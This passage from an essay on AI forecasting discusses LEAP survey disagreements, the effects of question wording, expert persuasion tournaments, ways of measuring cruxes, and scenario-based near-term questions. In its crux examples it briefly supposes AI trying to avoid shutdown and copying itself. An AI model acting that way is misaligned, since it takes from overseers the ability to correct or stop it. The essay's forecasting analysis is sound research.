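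These dates apply only to futures in which AGI arrives. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median is later than 2050. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, barring a deliberate slowdown, that AI better than *top* experts would arrive before 2028. The different definitions can't easily explain that gap, because their standard of ability is higher.

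A single median also hides how much the experts disagree with one another. For any question, the spread of the whole panel's forecasts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found that each part accounts for roughly half of the total. Suppose half of a panel expects AGI around 2035 and the other half around 2065. The median could be 2050, a date that hardly anyone on the panel considers likely. Knowing what both groups expect, and why, would help anyone planning for AI more than knowing the median.

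LEAP collects written reasons for forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that even agreement can be misleading, because people sometimes give the same forecast for different reasons. They would then react differently to the same news.

### How the wording changes the answer

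The 23% for rapid progress was the panel's forecast of the share of its members who would choose that description at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, which is not quite the probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers as the chance of each future. titotal, the critic of AI 2027's timelines model, explained the confusion in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

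Two forecasters can both expect "rapid" to get 30% of the panel's votes on average and still disagree about its chance of a majority. One is sure that progress will be a borderline case and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. The other sees a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody will, which makes the chance of a majority 30%. Both would give the same answer to the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording in December 2025. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers, defended the question itself, arguing that a future vote makes it possible to reward accurate answers about something that has no objective test.

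Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected that even the slow future contained a lot of progress, so experts could not choose stagnation and might have taken the three descriptions as a hint about what to expect. Murphy answered that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow future and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. The objection still has force, because only a second version of the question with different descriptions could show how much the choice of descriptions mattered.

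Other surveys have found very large effects. Bouchard cites a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy considers this mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities. If so, the answer format would change a forecast of 30% for a slow takeoff much less, but a panel's figure for human extinction may depend more on the format than on the experts' knowledge.

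Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may be the time companies need to adopt the technology, but different ways of asking about the same milestone also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

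One remedy is to describe the future in numbers and avoid terms such as AGI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, using a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 that got 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would be able to do various shares of all the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecast was 10 years for half the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. A scenario in which AI does "nearly all" human work could therefore refer to dates 25 years apart, depending on whether the phrase means 90% or 99%. The choice of experts also mattered, since those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier forecasts.

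For takeoff, it is unclear even what quantity to ask experts about. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters about the chance that AI would make AI progress three times as fast. No single benchmark can compare models so far apart in capability, and measuring how well they predict text misses the gains from later training. The survey therefore defined progress by how much more economically valuable an imaginary panel of experts would judge one model to be than another, so forecasters had to predict both AI progress and the panel's judgment of it.

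### Months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether exchanging arguments brings experts' forecasts closer together, as it should if they disagree because they have heard different arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject experts for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They were still far apart at the end, when the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

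A smaller project in April and May 2023 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, they read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe threatening humanity's existence by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

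Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

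The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. A commenter suggested that the group's position may explain this, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. If so, people who expect a fast takeoff have more reason to write scenarios than people who don't, which may help explain why the AI 2027 team received so few good alternatives.

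### How to measure a crux

The two groups then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's mind or reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. Some questions sound decisive but are nearly useless, so it helps to measure how much their answers would affect forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a takeoff that lasts under a year. Event A is 50% likely, and the forecast would rise to 50% if it happened and fall to 10% if it didn't. Event B is only 5% likely, but the forecast would rise to 60% if it happened. If B didn't happen, the forecast would fall only to about 28%, because the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, must average 30% (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 28.4% = 30%).

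A forecaster who trusts a probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is currently 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After the forecaster learns about A, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 half the time and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 the other half, or 0.17 on average. The same calculation for B gives 0.205.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 5% |
| Probability of the outcome if it happens | 50% | 60% |
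| Probability of the outcome if it doesn't | 10% | 28% |
| Expected Brier score afterwards | 0.170 | 0.205 |
| Expected reduction from 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

A is worth about eight times as much as B, although B would be the more dramatic news. B will probably not happen, and the forecaster would learn very little from its absence. Learning the outcome itself would reduce the score by the full 0.21. A provides 19% of that reduction, and B about 2%. This percentage is the same quantity as an input's share of the variance in a takeoff model, so forecasters can rank the events in a story and the inputs to a model on one scale. B can still be worth watching as a warning, since the probability would double if it happened.

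A question that is informative to both sides may not bring them closer together. Suppose a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and a worried expert gives it 20%. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will try to avoid being shut down by 2030, and would move to 5.5% on catastrophe if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The expert thinks there is an 80% chance, and would move to 24% or 4%. The gap between them would shrink from 19 percentage points to 18.5 if it happened and 3.5 if it didn't. Both can expect the gap to narrow only because they disagree about how likely the event is. If they agreed on that, neither could expect the answer to narrow the gap, because each person's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the present one.

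The real participants found no crux nearly as good. One of their best for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They could expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. Even a high score for AI 2027's early chapters would therefore probably have done little to settle this dispute.

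### Finding better questions through interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find informative questions more systematically. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. An expert could then name further events that would matter if the first one happened. This produces a tree of conditional forecasts, much like a scenario that keeps its branches and has a probability on each.

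The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

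The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response, was worth 6.3% as much as learning the final answer. A popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence was worth 0.14% as much. Questions on forecasting sites tend to be about capabilities, but evidence of actual harm mattered most to these superforecasters. The ranking rests on quick judgements by eight people about tiny probabilities. It applies only to extinction, so a list of cruxes for takeoff speed would need new interviews, and the original ones took a lot of work.

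The method assumes that people can say in advance how they would react to news. Researchers can start to check this in 2030 by asking the same forecasters whether they changed their minds as much as they expected. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters could do more than compare answers to shared questions. One forecaster could take another's whole list of causes, put in different probabilities and see what forecast results. This would show whether the two disagree about the probabilities or about which causes matter.

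### Whether the experts are right

A panel can show what experts believe and some of their reasons, but their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, so their short-term records give no reason to prefer either group's probability of extinction.

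In Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

LEAP's early results fit this pattern. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in September 2026. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5% chance of it happening that early. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

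The panel has become somewhat more bullish. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The misses all concern the pace of progress, so they are a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier but provide little evidence about its estimates of risk.

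### From distant scenarios to questions for next year

In a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to test long-term scenarios sooner. Planners first write several very different futures. They then identify events in the next months or years that would be more likely if the world were heading toward one future rather than another, and ask forecasters how likely those events are. As the forecasts come in, planners can see which future is becoming more likely.

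Suppose a panel gives a slow future a 25% chance, a moderate one 50% and a rapid one 25%, then asks whether AI will do more than half of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2027. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Future | Chance of a "yes" in that future | Probability after a "yes" | Probability after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 7% | 50% |
| Moderate | 60% | 52% | 47% |
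| Rapid | 95% | 41% | 3% |

A "no" would almost rule out the rapid future, while a "yes" would leave the moderate one most likely. Forecasters get the question from the story and use the probabilities to interpret the answer. The second column is the weak point, because forecasters have to judge how likely a "yes" is in each future, and nobody will ever observe more than one of them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for governments. They suggest that officials decide in advance which events, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, would make them reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about decisions, such as how expected dates would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

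Such questions are closer to what officials need, but the answers don't necessarily measure the effect of the decision. Forecasters might give a fast takeoff a 30% chance if the US and China agree on limits and 25% if they don't, only because governments are more likely to agree when AI is already advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters can reduce this problem by describing the state of AI just before the decision, as a good scenario does.

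A panel can also estimate something that a model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's latest dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so Macroscopic Ventures asked forecasters from the Swift Centre how likely a slowdown is. The forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added the panel's full forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates, which made the median seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. If governments are more likely to act when progress frightens them, most of the delay would occur in the fastest takeoffs.
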